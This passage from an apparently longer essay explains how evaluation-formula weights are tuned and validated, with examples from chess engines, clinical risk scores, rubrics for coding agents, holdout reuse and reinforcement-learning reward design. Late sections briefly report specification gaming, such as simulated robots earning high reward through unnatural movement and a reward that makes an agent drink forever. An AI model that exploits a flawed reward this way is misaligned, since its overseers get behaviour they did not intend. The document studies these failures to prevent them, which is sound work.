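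Reviewing the weights catches only the distortions that look odd. In *Experiments with eval tuning*, from March 2015, Jon Dart (posting as jdart) described trying to tune many of Arasan's weights at once on about 3.5 million positions from relatively high-level games. The error fell from 0.4776 to 0.4623 and the new weights looked reasonable to him, but the program was 10 Elo weaker in test games. Another programmer, Martin Sedlak, asked whether he had first fitted the constant *K* that links scores to results, and Dart said he probably hadn't optimised it. A poorly fitted *K* may explain the failure, but nobody could have detected it by reading the weights.

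### Correlation without causation

Österlund's main worry was that a component might correlate with winning without causing it. He had no chess example of this and used a textbook one instead. Drownings rise when ice cream sales rise, but banning ice cream wouldn't prevent any drownings.

Suppose a chess program tends to trade queens when it has an advantage that its formula only partly measures. Positions without queens will then end better for the side that traded than the formula predicts, so tuning will add a bonus for trading. The bonus makes the formula's predictions about those games more accurate. But the program also uses the formula to choose its moves, so it will now trade queens in level positions, where the trade gains nothing.

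One safeguard is to give each weight a permitted range. A programmer who believes that queen trades are roughly neutral can let that weight vary only between −10 and 10 centipawns, which limits the harm a false bonus can do. A finite range also guarantees that a search over whole-number weights eventually stops, as Österlund notes.

Playing new games with the tuned weights can correct the bonus, because those games will include queen trades that the program made only because of it. These trades don't lead to extra wins, so the next round of tuning should lower the weight. Österlund defended the method by saying that it worked in Texel, perhaps because correlation, while not causation, "sure is a hint".

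### Learning from the program's own mistakes

New games don't help if the program can't play a position well enough to show what it is worth. Österlund gives the example of the ending with king, bishop and knight against a lone king. Correct play wins it, but a program that can't force the mate will only draw these games.

With a bishop and a knight at 300 centipawns each, the formula scores the ending at +600. Texel's curve converts this to an expected result of 0.98, which is a large error when the recorded result is 0.5. If the formula has a component for this ending, the tuning search will set its weight to about −600, cancelling the whole advantage. The program then no longer scores the ending as an advantage, so it rarely reaches it, and later games contain even less evidence that the weight is wrong.

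The remedy is to anchor the component by fixing its weight from outside knowledge and leaving it out of the search. The winner of this ending is known from chess theory, so the programmer can set the score by hand. Samuel fixed his piece-advantage term in the same way. Including games by stronger players would also help.

### Reversed signs

When two components overlap, a search can give one of them a weight with the wrong sign, as Newman warned. Suppose the dean has two ratings of each lecturer's teaching, one from students and one from colleagues. She standardises both, and they correlate at 0.9. Each really deserves a weight of 0.25 in predicting the panel's score, so each correlates with that score at 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. In her sample, by luck, the correlations are 0.50 for the student ratings and 0.44 for the colleagues' ratings. For two standardised components, least squares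 gives

$$w_1=\frac{r_1-\rho\,r_2}{1-\rho^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{r_2-\rho\,r_1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their correlations with the criterion and ρ is their correlation with each other. The student ratings get (0.50 − 0.9 × 0.44)/0.19 = 0.55, and the colleagues' ratings get (0.44 − 0.9 × 0.50)/0.19 = −0.05. With 100 lecturers, one of the two weights would come out negative about one time in five.

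The resulting scores still correlate at 0.96 with the ideal ones, because most lecturers do well on both ratings or badly on both. But if two lecturers have the same student rating, the formula now gives a higher score to the one whose colleagues rated her teaching lower, so a lecturer who knew the weights could raise her score by getting worse ratings from her colleagues.

Robert Hyatt, Crafty's author, replied to jdart that he had had a similar problem with overlapping components. He had tried tuning Crafty by simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts worse settings to avoid getting stuck. It produced the most bizarre tables of square values he had ever seen, and Crafty lost at least 10 Elo. He and his colleague then tried tuning smaller groups of weights, such as those for pawns alone, but never gained anything. Hyatt suspected that too many components measured the same things,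 so the search could repeatedly raise two weights and lower a third with little effect on the fit. He later rewrote Crafty's pawn components to remove much of the overlap.

Österlund took the opposite view. He considered it an advantage of his method that components no longer have to be independent, because the search handles the dependencies. Both views can be right, because a search can find a good combined score from overlapping components, as the dean's 0.96 shows, and still return nearly arbitrary individual weights. The weights then fail in positions where the components no longer vary together.

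The simplest way to prevent a weight from having the wrong sign is to restrict its sign during the fit. If the dean requires both weights to be at least zero, the fit gives the student ratings a weight of 0.50 and the colleagues' ratings a weight of zero. These scores correlate at 0.97 with the ideal ones, slightly better than before, but the formula now ignores the colleagues' ratings. A component with several levels needs a monotonicity rule, which makes the score move in only one direction as the level rises. For example, a chess programmer might require that the bonus for a passed pawn never shrink as the pawn gets closer to promotion.

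### A penalty for leaving the designer's weights

A softer limit lets every weight move but charges for the distance. The search minimises

$$E(w)+\lambda\sum_j\big(w_j-w_j^{0}\big)^2,$$

where *E* is the mean squared error, *w*ⱼ⁰ is the weight the designer chose for component *j*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the designer's weights have no influence, and as λ grows the result approaches them. The components have to be on a common scale first, or the penalty will depend on the units.

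Suppose the dean's own weights were 0.30 for the student ratings and 0.20 for the colleagues' ratings. The table shows the result of the penalised search on the same sample.

| λ | Student ratings | Colleagues' ratings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.52 | −0.03 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Very large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The sum of the weights hardly changes, because the two ratings usually rise and fall together and so the data determine it well. The data contain little evidence on how to divide that sum between the two ratings, so even a mild penalty has a large effect on the division. A penalty is therefore more selective than a fixed range, since it restrains weights mostly where there is little evidence. With 100 lecturers, a λ of 0.1 gives the dean's weights about as much influence as ten more lecturers would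 have. She should lower λ as her data grow, and can choose its value by testing several on held-out data.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) instead uses hard limits to keep weights near the designer's. It adjusts rubric weights while training language models to answer medical questions. Each requirement in a rubric belongs to one of four classes, from nice-to-have to things the answer must avoid, and each class has a base weight. The method multiplies the base weight by a factor no larger than the smallest ratio between the base weights of neighbouring classes, and no smaller than the inverse of that ratio. If the base weights were 1, 2, 4 and 8, every weight could at most double or halve.

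The first rule alone would let a nice-to-have rise to 2 while a should-have fell to 1, so a second rule keeps the classes in order among requirements of the same type. A third keeps the average adjustment (on a logarithmic scale) at zero, so some weights can rise only if others fall. Fan and Yoon raise the weights of requirements that the model keeps failing, so they aren't tuning to an outside criterion. The same three rules would work in a search that tunes weights to such a criterion.

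### A few small whole numbers

Doctors often use formulas with only a handful of components and weights such as 1 or 2, so that they can add up the points in their heads. A panel of experts wrote one of the best known, CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of a stroke from five yes-or-no questions. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, show how to find the best formula of this kind from data. Their search minimises

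$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\big)+C_0\cdot(\text{number of nonzero weights}),$$

where *sᵢ* is the score of case *i*, and *yᵢ* is +1 if the outcome occurred and −1 if it didn't. The first part is the same measure of fit as in logistic regression. The second charges *C*₀ for each component in use, so a component stays only if it improves the fit by more than that. Every weight must be a whole number, for example from −5 to 5.

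These limits leave the search few ways to fit chance patterns in the data. Five chosen components with whole-number weights from −5 to 5 allow only 161,051 combinations. A doctor can also read the whole formula and notice if a weight looks wrong. The designer can add rules, such as allowing "male" or "female" in the formula but not both, which removes one source of overlap.

Many people build such formulas by running an ordinary regression and then either rounding the weights or replacing each one with +1 or −1. Ustun and Rudin compared these shortcuts with their own search on six data sets, allowing at most five components per formula. The table shows the results for weights of ±1. AUC is the share of pairs of one case with the outcome and one without in which the score ranks the case with the outcome higher. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk.

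| Outcome | AUC, weights of ±1 | AUC, optimised | Calibration error, weights of ±1 | Calibration error, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 0.814 | 0.854 | 25.4% | 2.6% |
| Breast cancer | 0.842 | 0.843 | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.969 | 0.989 | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| Arrest after release from prison | 0.698 | 0.699 | 21.8% | 2.4% |
| Spam email | 0.861 | 0.928 | 33.4% | 11.7% |
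| New bank account after a sales call | 0.715 | 0.760 | 6.2% | 1.3% |

For breast cancer and rearrest, weights of ±1 rank the cases as well as the optimised weights do, much as Dawes would have expected. But they give poor estimates of the risk, which matters if a doctor uses those estimates to choose a treatment. In the sales-call data, plain rounding turned every weight into zero, so the formula gave everyone the same score.

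### Fitting rubric weights to the results of coding agents

Designers can set a rubric's weights by hand. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also lists weights learned from preference data, derived from correlations within the rubric, or adapted during training. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), Yao, Zeng and colleagues fit the weights to outcomes and combine several of the limits above.

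Yao and colleagues use rubrics to score coding agents, which are language models that fix bugs in real software by reading files, editing code and running commands. Tests show whether a fix works, but only after a long and expensive attempt, so the researchers wanted to score an attempt after its first 40 steps. For each task, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol compares earlier attempts that passed the tests with ones that failed, and writes a rubric with initial weights. A cheaper model then marks each attempt from 1 to 5 on every item of the rubric, and the score is the weighted average of the marks.

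The initial weights often gave too much importance to secondary behaviour and too little to the mistake that decided the task, so a search adjusts them separately for each task. The search uses agreement between the scores and the test results as its criterion. Agreement is the share of pairs, each with one attempt that passed and one that failed, in which the passing attempt scores higher.

The search can't change the text of an item, the meaning of its marks or whether it counts for or against an attempt. A weight must be 0 or lie between 0.5 and 5.0 in steps of 0.1, so no item in use can count more than ten times as much as another. At most six items can have a nonzero weight.

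The search starts from 12 sets of weights. Some may have equal or random weights, and others may keep only the items that GPT-5.6 Sol weighted most heavily. In each of up to five rounds per set, the search goes through the items and gives each the permitted weight that produces the best agreement. It then tries up to two swaps, each replacing an item in use with an unused one, and keeps the best of the 12 results.

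The last safeguard deals with errors in the marks. The search makes 200 copies of the marks, giving each mark in each copy a 10% chance of dropping by one and a 10% chance of rising by one. It then maximises the average agreement over all the copies.

Suppose a passing attempt has marks of 4 and 2 on two items, and a failing one has 3 and 4. With weights of 2.1 and 1, the weighted totals are 10.4 and 10.3. With weights of 5 and 1, they are 22 and 19. Both settings correctly rank the passing attempt higher on the original marks, but the first does so by only 0.1. On altered marks, the first keeps the right order about 72% of the time and the second about 83%, so averaging over the altered copies favours the setting with the larger margin.

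Yao and colleagues fitted the weights on 13,639 pairs. On 3,410 held-out pairs, agreement rose from 66.4% with the initial weights to 72.9%. But they split the data by pair rather than by attempt. If four of eight attempts at a task pass, pairing each pass with each failure gives 16 pairs, so the attempts in a held-out pair will almost always have appeared in other pairs during the search. The gain on entirely new attempts could be smaller. When they later used the rubrics to train a model, agreement on its new attempts was 60.9%, though they caution that this figure isn't directly comparable, because the model's behaviour changed as it learned.

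They also didn't test which of the limits helped. Their ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, instead test rubrics used to choose the most promising of several unfinished attempts. In those experiments, the rubrics keep the weights that a language model assigned. The table shows the change in the percentage of 100 tasks solved, averaged over four attempt lengths, for two models.

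| Part removed | Qwen 3.6 27B | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Judging attempts side by side | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Lessons from earlier tasks | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| Continuing several attempts instead of only the best | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| Dropping attempts that have got worse | +1.3 | −1.5 |
| Extra items to break ties | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The 6.5-point gain in agreement therefore comes from the whole fitting procedure, including its limits. The limits are there because an unrestricted search might have done worse on the held-out pairs, but it might also have done just as well.

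### What a wrong limit costs

Every limit relies on the designer's judgement, so a wrong judgement can keep the weights wrong. Suppose the dean has student and colleague ratings of teaching, and both partly reflect how likeable a lecturer is, but the colleagues' ratings do so more. The right weights might then be 0.50 for the student ratings and −0.20 for the colleagues', because subtracting some of the colleagues' ratings removes the effect of likeability from the students'. If the dean forbids negative weights, the best weights she can get are 0.32 and 0.

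The correlation with the panel's score falls only from 0.33 to 0.32, so she is unlikely to notice. But the weight on the student ratings is now a third too low because it compensates for the forbidden weight, just as the weight for a queen on b7 compensated for a missing component. Adding more lecturers won't correct this, because the rule still applies. If she used a penalty instead, more data could eventually outweigh it, provided she lowers λ.

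A weight that ends up exactly at its limit, like the zero here, suggests that a value outside the limit would fit the data better. The dean can relax that one limit, run the search again and compare the two versions on held-out lecturers. Reaching the limit doesn't show whether the designer was right to set it. Crafty's penalty for blocked positions would have survived the search if its author had held it constant, and the penalty would have been useful against people but probably pointless against other programs.

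To measure how much a limit worsens the fit, one has to separate its effect from failures of the search. Ustun and Rudin worked with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital on a formula that predicts seizures in intensive care, using 5,427 recordings of brain activity and 87 possible components. A first formula with six components had an AUC of 0.819. Its weights already had to have the signs that medical knowledge implies.

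The doctors then asked for something quicker to use, with at most four components and several restrictions on how these could be combined. One was that a history of seizures must not lower the predicted risk. The best formula within these limits had an AUC of 0.801. The drop of 0.018 is small compared with the variation between the five test sets, where the formula's AUC ranged from 0.758 to 0.841.

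Unlike the shortcuts based on rounding, the search used here can prove that no other permitted formula fits the training data better. Under the same limits, the best shortcut reached an AUC of only about 0.75. A hospital relying on the shortcuts would have seen the AUC fall by about 0.07 and might have dropped the doctors' rules, even though the shortcuts caused most of the loss.

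## How is a tuned formula validated?

The usual way to check tuned weights is to test them on data the search hasn't seen. The test is informative only if the data are new in the way the designer's claim requires and nobody has used them to choose the weights.

### What to hold out

If Österlund had held out every tenth position in Texel's data, nearly all the held-out positions would have come from games also used for tuning. Weights that fitted quirks of those games would have done well on the held-out positions too. To test the weights on new games, he would have had to hold out whole games.

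Related cases also make a held-out set smaller than it looks. If the errors on *m* cases from the same game correlate at ρ, then *N* cases contain about as much information as

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With Texel's roughly 140 positions per game and a correlation of 0.5, a held-out set of 88,000 positions is worth about 1,250.

The right split depends on what the designer wants to claim.

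| Claim about the tuned formula | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| It predicts results in new games between the same programs | Whole games |
| It works against unfamiliar opponents | Every game against some of the opponents |
| It can rank translation systems that don't exist yet | All output from the newest systems |
| It will still work next year | The latest period |
| It works on legal texts as well as news | One whole domain |

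Designers often make mistakes when validating a formula that will score newer systems than the ones it was tuned on. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) discusses language models that judge search results in place of people. Researchers usually test such a judge on an existing collection, by checking whether it picks out the systems that were best when the collection was made. But the judge will be used to find the best of the next generation of systems, which may work quite differently. Fitting on older systems and testing on the newest comes closer to that use.

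A split by period also needs a gap between the training and test data. A trading rule that uses a 20-day average price still depends on 19 days of training data on the first day of the test period. The platform that Santoni and colleagues describe therefore removes the data around each boundary and skips a further stretch after it.

### How a search inflates its own result

Suppose a search compares 100 equally good weight settings and keeps the one with the highest measured agreement. Each measurement is the setting's true agreement plus a sampling error with standard deviation *s*. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 100 is 2.5*s* on average, so the selected setting looks that much better than it is.

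With 500 judged pairs and a true agreement of 50%, *s* is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the winner's measured agreement is about 5.6 points too high. The table gives this inflation in percentage points for other cases.

| Equally good settings tried | 500 judged pairs | 5,000 judged pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 2.7 |

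Most searches over weights inflate the result less than this, because similar settings make similar errors. If two settings put 95% of the pairs in the same order, and each is right half the time, their errors correlate at 0.9. Error that all the settings share doesn't affect which one wins, so only the remaining error inflates the result. For a correlation of ρ, the inflation is 2.5*s*√(1 − ρ), which at 0.9 reduces the 5.6 points to 1.8. When Santoni and colleagues correct a trading rule's record for the number of settings tried, they allow for this by estimating how many independent trials the correlated ones amount to and using that smaller number.

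Settings also differ in real quality, so one that is clearly the best will usually score highest in validation. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analyses searches over the settings of machine learning models. It finds no overtuning in about 60% of the runs, where overtuning means that a search moves to a setting that does better on the validation data but worse on new data.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) discusses the same inflation in prompt tuning for language models, where developers may use the same examples to pick the best prompt and to report its score. Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. The remedy is to measure the winner again on held-out cases. The new score still contains some error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

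### Why held-out data wear out

This remedy works only once. If the dean dislikes the result on her held-out lecturers, changes the formula and tests it on them again, she is now tuning it on the held-out data. The danger is greater than the table above suggests, because she can use each result to decide what to try next.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses pure noise to show that a formula can score well on held-out data and still fail on fresh data if the held-out data helped choose its variables. The experiment used 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label of +1 or −1. No formula can predict such labels more than half the time. A simulated analyst kept a variable only if it correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard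 deviation each time. The analyst then added up 500 of these variables with equal weights, each signed by the direction of its correlation. The sum matched over 63% of the labels in both sets but only half of the labels in fresh data.

The size of the error follows from the selection rule, which keeps only correlations that exceed one standard deviation. Chance correlations that pass average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015 with 10,000 cases. One such variable is useless on its own, but over 500 variables the chance correlations add up to 7.6, while the random spread of the sum grows only to √500, or 22.4. The sum is therefore shifted towards the right label by 0.34 of its standard deviation and is right 63% of the time. Picking the best of 10,000 unrelated formulas on the same held-out set would have inflated the result by only about 2 percentage points.

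Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, in which the analyst can access the held-out data only through a program. For each formula the analyst submits, the program compares the formula's average results on the training and held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, 0.04 in their experiment, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out average with random noise added. The program also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops answering once it has returned a fixed number of noisy held-out averages.

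In the experiment, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting the held-out data. When 20 of the variables were related to the label, the analyst still found a good formula. The mathematical guarantee requires about 70 million held-out cases for 1,000 answers that are all accurate to within 0.05, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. The experiment used 10,000 cases, with a smaller threshold and less noise than the guarantee requires.

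*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the simpler problem of a competition, where the organiser only has to keep track of the best result so far. Its method releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that step. Suppose the best agreement is 70% and the step is one point. A developer whose setting scores 70.6% is told 70% again, while one whose setting scores 71.3% is told 71%. The published best can rise at most 100 times, so the answers reveal little about the held-out data, however many settings people submit. The worst error grows with only the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

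This protection may be weaker for formulas with several components. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies benchmarks with several criteria, where developers can ask for the best result so far under any weighting. Because each weighting has its own best result, developers have many more ways to make progress and receive a new answer. The paper proves that, over a certain range, the extra test data needed for safe reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A designer can partly avoid this problem by fixing the weights before anyone sees the held-out results and by not publishing the results for each component.

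*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) further restricts the test results that are revealed. Its method, REUSE, is for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves and test each change on the same data. REUSE tells the agent only whether a change is accepted or rejected, not its score. It also divides the permitted risk of error among all possible sequences of decisions.

### Sealed tests and the MinervaScore

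The simplest safeguard is to hold out a final test set and use it only once. Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning competitions, shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data and decides the final ranking on another. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions and reusing each one as a validation set after it has served as a test set.

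Santoni and colleagues used a sealed test on the MinervaScore, their own grade for trading rules. In simulated markets, where they knew which rules had a real advantage, the score ranked a good rule above a lucky one 98.9% of the time. They then took 352 rules tuned on real prices from 2016 to 2018, and fixed the rules' scores and the analysis before opening the data for 2018 to 2020. The correlation between the scores and the rules' later risk-adjusted returns was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

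The null result doesn't show that the score is useless. Only 45% of the rules had a positive risk-adjusted return, so there may have been little real advantage to detect. But the simulations alone would have made the score look much better. After opening the data, Santoni and colleagues corrected a component of the score and repeated the test. The second result was also null, and they labelled it exploratory because the data were no longer sealed.

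Santoni and colleagues also admit that their own service has the problem of repeated looks. A user can submit a trading rule, read its score, change the rule and submit it again on the same prices. The score corrects for the settings that the platform's search tried, but it can't correct for the variants that the user tried and rejected. They call this "a first-order limitation". They sealed the data for their own study, but the service still lacks a reusable holdout and a limit on queries, which they describe as "necessary product work".

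### How much damage reuse does in practice

Machine learning researchers have reused a few test sets for years, and this seems to have caused less overfitting than the theory allows. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions that compared results on the reused test data with results on fresh data of the same kind and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt also found little overfitting in the one real competition they examined, although entrants often complain about it on Kaggle's forums.

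Researchers have also followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled images. Accuracy dropped by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet set, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that the models' improvements on the old test sets largely carried over to the new ones, whereas they should have disappeared if the models had mainly fitted chance features of the old sets.

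One reason may be that successive models make similar mistakes, which limits the inflation just as correlated weight settings do. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives a second reason, which is that test results reveal less when each case has many possible answers. That reason hardly applies when weights are fitted to pairs, because each pair has only two possible answers.

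The size of the test set also matters. ImageNet's has 50,000 images, so the sampling error in measured accuracy has a standard deviation of at most 0.22 percentage points, a tenth of the figure for 500 judged pairs. The good record of large public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about a formula that its designer has tested fifty times on the same few hundred judgements.

### Testing the purpose directly

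Even a held-out set that was never used in tuning measures only how well the formula agrees with the criterion it was tuned to fit. Jon Dart's tuned weights for the chess program Arasan fitted game results better than the old ones but made the program weaker. A game program's purpose is to win, so the direct test is a match. For a service, the direct test is an A/B test. Dietz and colleagues describe A/B testing, together with manual assessment, as the usual method in industry.

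The formula that guided the optimisation can't also be used to validate the result. Dietz and colleagues took search systems from a 2024 competition and reordered their results with Umbrela, a language model that judges relevance. The results improved according to human judgements. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered results, it gave twelve systems ranking scores (NDCG) above 0.95, while human judgements put them between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human judges disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate before the reordering.

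Direct tests need a lot of data. If 80% of subscribers renew, an A/B test needs about 2.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.1 percentage points.

Without draws, the standard error of the score in one of Texel's 32,000-game test matches is 0.5/√32,000, or 0.28 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or 0.55 points. Near an even score, one percentage point is worth about 6.95 Elo, so the margin is 3.8 Elo either way. Draws make it smaller, and if half the games are drawn it is 2.7 Elo.

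The smallest gains from tuning Texel, in the list that Österlund posted in Likens's thread, were 2.8 and 4.0 Elo. The first is within the maximum margin of error and the second is just outside it, so neither is conclusive on its own. The three stages in which he let the search adjust more weights gained 12.6 Elo together. Their combined margin is at most 6.6, because errors in separate matches partly cancel, so those stages almost certainly helped overall. The total gain was 99.6 Elo, with a margin of about 10. These margins don't account for selection. If Österlund listed only the changes that had tested well, the total is somewhat too high. He would have needed up to 464,000 games to measure a single change to within 1 Elo.

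### Stopping a match early

Informally stopping a match once the result looks clear raises the risk of declaring a false winner. A programmer who checks a match between two equally strong programs ten times, and stops as soon as the lead reaches the usual 5% significance threshold, will declare a false winner about 19% of the time.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, allows a check after every game. Stockfish's developers use it to test changes. The programmer chooses two hypotheses, for example that the new weights gain nothing and that they gain 5 Elo. Without draws, these give winning chances *p*₀ = 0.5 and *p*₁ = 0.5072. After *W* wins and *L* losses, the programmer calculates

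$$\Lambda = W\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}+L\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0},$$

the logarithm of how much more probable the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. Each win adds 0.0143 and each loss subtracts 0.0145. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the match ends when Λ reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and the programmer accepts the new weights. It also ends at −2.94, and the programmer rejects them.

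If the new weights gain 5 Elo, the match lasts about 25,600 games on average, compared with 52,000 for a fixed-length match with the same error rates. A change that gains 20 Elo passes after about 4,000 games. The match is longest, at about 42,000 games, when the gain is 2.5 Elo, halfway between the hypotheses. Practical versions also account for draws.

The test gives a yes-or-no result and doesn't measure the gain well. A match often ends at the upper limit just after a run of luck, so the score at that point tends to exaggerate the improvement. About five of every 100 worthless changes will still pass.

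### Weights that suit only one optimiser

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward, and the reward is often an evaluation formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) asked researchers how they had designed their reward formulas. All eight teams that explained their process had written a weighted sum and then changed its weights or components by trial and error until the program drove acceptably.

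Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, examined how this affects the reward. They used a small simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 time steps, the program can move, eat or drink. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its true performance is the number of steps in which it isn't hungry. The reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

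The researchers trained programs on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by true performance. They then ranked them again after changing one setting of the learning algorithm, either the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, or the learning rate, which controls how strongly each experience changes the program. For 107 rewards written by people, they also changed the algorithm itself.

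| What changed | Rewards | Kendall's tau between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

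The rewards that worked best in one setup were therefore almost no guide to which would work best in another. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each result averages only ten training runs. One reward produced an average of about 232,000 steps without hunger, out of a possible million, with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In thirty further runs of each, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The original gap was among the largest the researchers had found, so it was likely to shrink on retesting (the winner's curse). It nearly halved, but remained large and statistically significant.

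Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. On average they tried four rewards. The researchers then tested all of each person's rewards with three standard algorithms. Twenty-two people had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One person abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 under DDQN for one that scored 1,031. This is a generous definition of overfitting, since one better result is enough. The study also used only one simple world.

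More than half of the 30 also submitted rewards that were wrong for any algorithm. Most had rated how good each state was without considering that rewards add up over time. One gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, and under that reward the best strategy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

### Why a second optimiser is necessary

An optimiser here means any process that raises the score, such as a learning algorithm, a game program's search or a person who knows the formula. Write the performance that weights *w* produce with optimiser *o* as

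$$y(w,o)=m(w)+g(w,o),$$

where *m* is the average over optimisers and *g* is how much better or worse these weights suit this one. A designer who tunes with a single optimiser picks weights for which the sum is high, and so tends to pick a high *g* as well as a high *m*. More runs with the same optimiser can't separate the two, because *g* isn't noise and comes back every time. Only a run with another optimiser can.

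If performance varies equally under two optimisers, the correlation between the two sets of results is the average share of an advantage that carries over from one to the other. For normally distributed results, a tau of 0.12 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19. In Booth's environment, a reward that was far above average at one discount factor would therefore keep, on average, about a fifth of that advantage at another.

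This matters when more than one optimiser will use the formula, as with a published metric, a reward that researchers use to compare algorithms, or a rubric that developers will use to train future models. It doesn't matter for Texel's weights, which only need to suit Texel's own search.

When optimisation produces bad results, the designer also needs to know whether the formula or the optimiser is at fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example from simulated humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained programs earned more than 75% of the reward supplied with the benchmark, and the raters, two of the paper's authors, judged that all nine moved unnaturally. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward,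 so the fault was in the reward formula.

### An order for the tests

The cheap tests should come first, because they can rule out bad weights before the designer spends sealed data or computing time on them.

1. Fit the weights. Before the search starts, split the data by game, system, period or domain, and seal one part. Keep a count of the settings tried, including those tried by hand.
2. Perturb the weights. Change each by 20% in both directions and recalculate the agreement on the tuning data. If it drops sharply, the search has probably found a lucky peak. When Santoni and colleagues did this with the MinervaScore, the new rankings correlated with the old at 0.997 or more. Such stability doesn't show that the weights are right, and here it arose partly because one component, with a weight of 0.35, supplied 77% of the variation in the score.
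3. Open the sealed data once. Test the old weights and equal weights on the same cases, and decide beforehand how large a lead the new weights need. If they fail, these cases become tuning data and the next attempt needs a new sealed set.
4. Test the purpose, with a match, an A/B test or, for a rubric, readers who don't know which version produced which answer. Fix the number of games or users in advance, or use a sequential test.
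5. Optimise against the formula with at least two different optimisers, and have people examine the results with the highest scores. If quality rises under only one optimiser, the designer should recommend the weights only for use with that one. If the score rises under both and quality under neither, the formula needs a new component or a different rule, and the designer has to start again from the first step.

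## Why does optimising a score separate it from quality?

A formula can agree well with quality on ordinary cases and still overrate the ones that score highest. To see why, write the score *M* as the target quality *G* plus an error:

$$M = G + \varepsilon.$$

The error covers everything the formula gets wrong about a case, including missing components, poor measurements and bad weights.

### The best of 1,000 applicants

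Suppose the dean has 1,000 applicants for one post. Their quality and the formula's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula is then right on average, and its scores correlate with quality at 0.71, higher than most of the correlations Dawes collected.

The highest of 1,000 draws from such a distribution is 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so each accounts for half of the top score on average. The dean therefore hires someone with an average quality of 2.29, while the best applicant has an average quality of 3.24.

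| Applicants | Top score | Quality of the top scorer | Quality of the best applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

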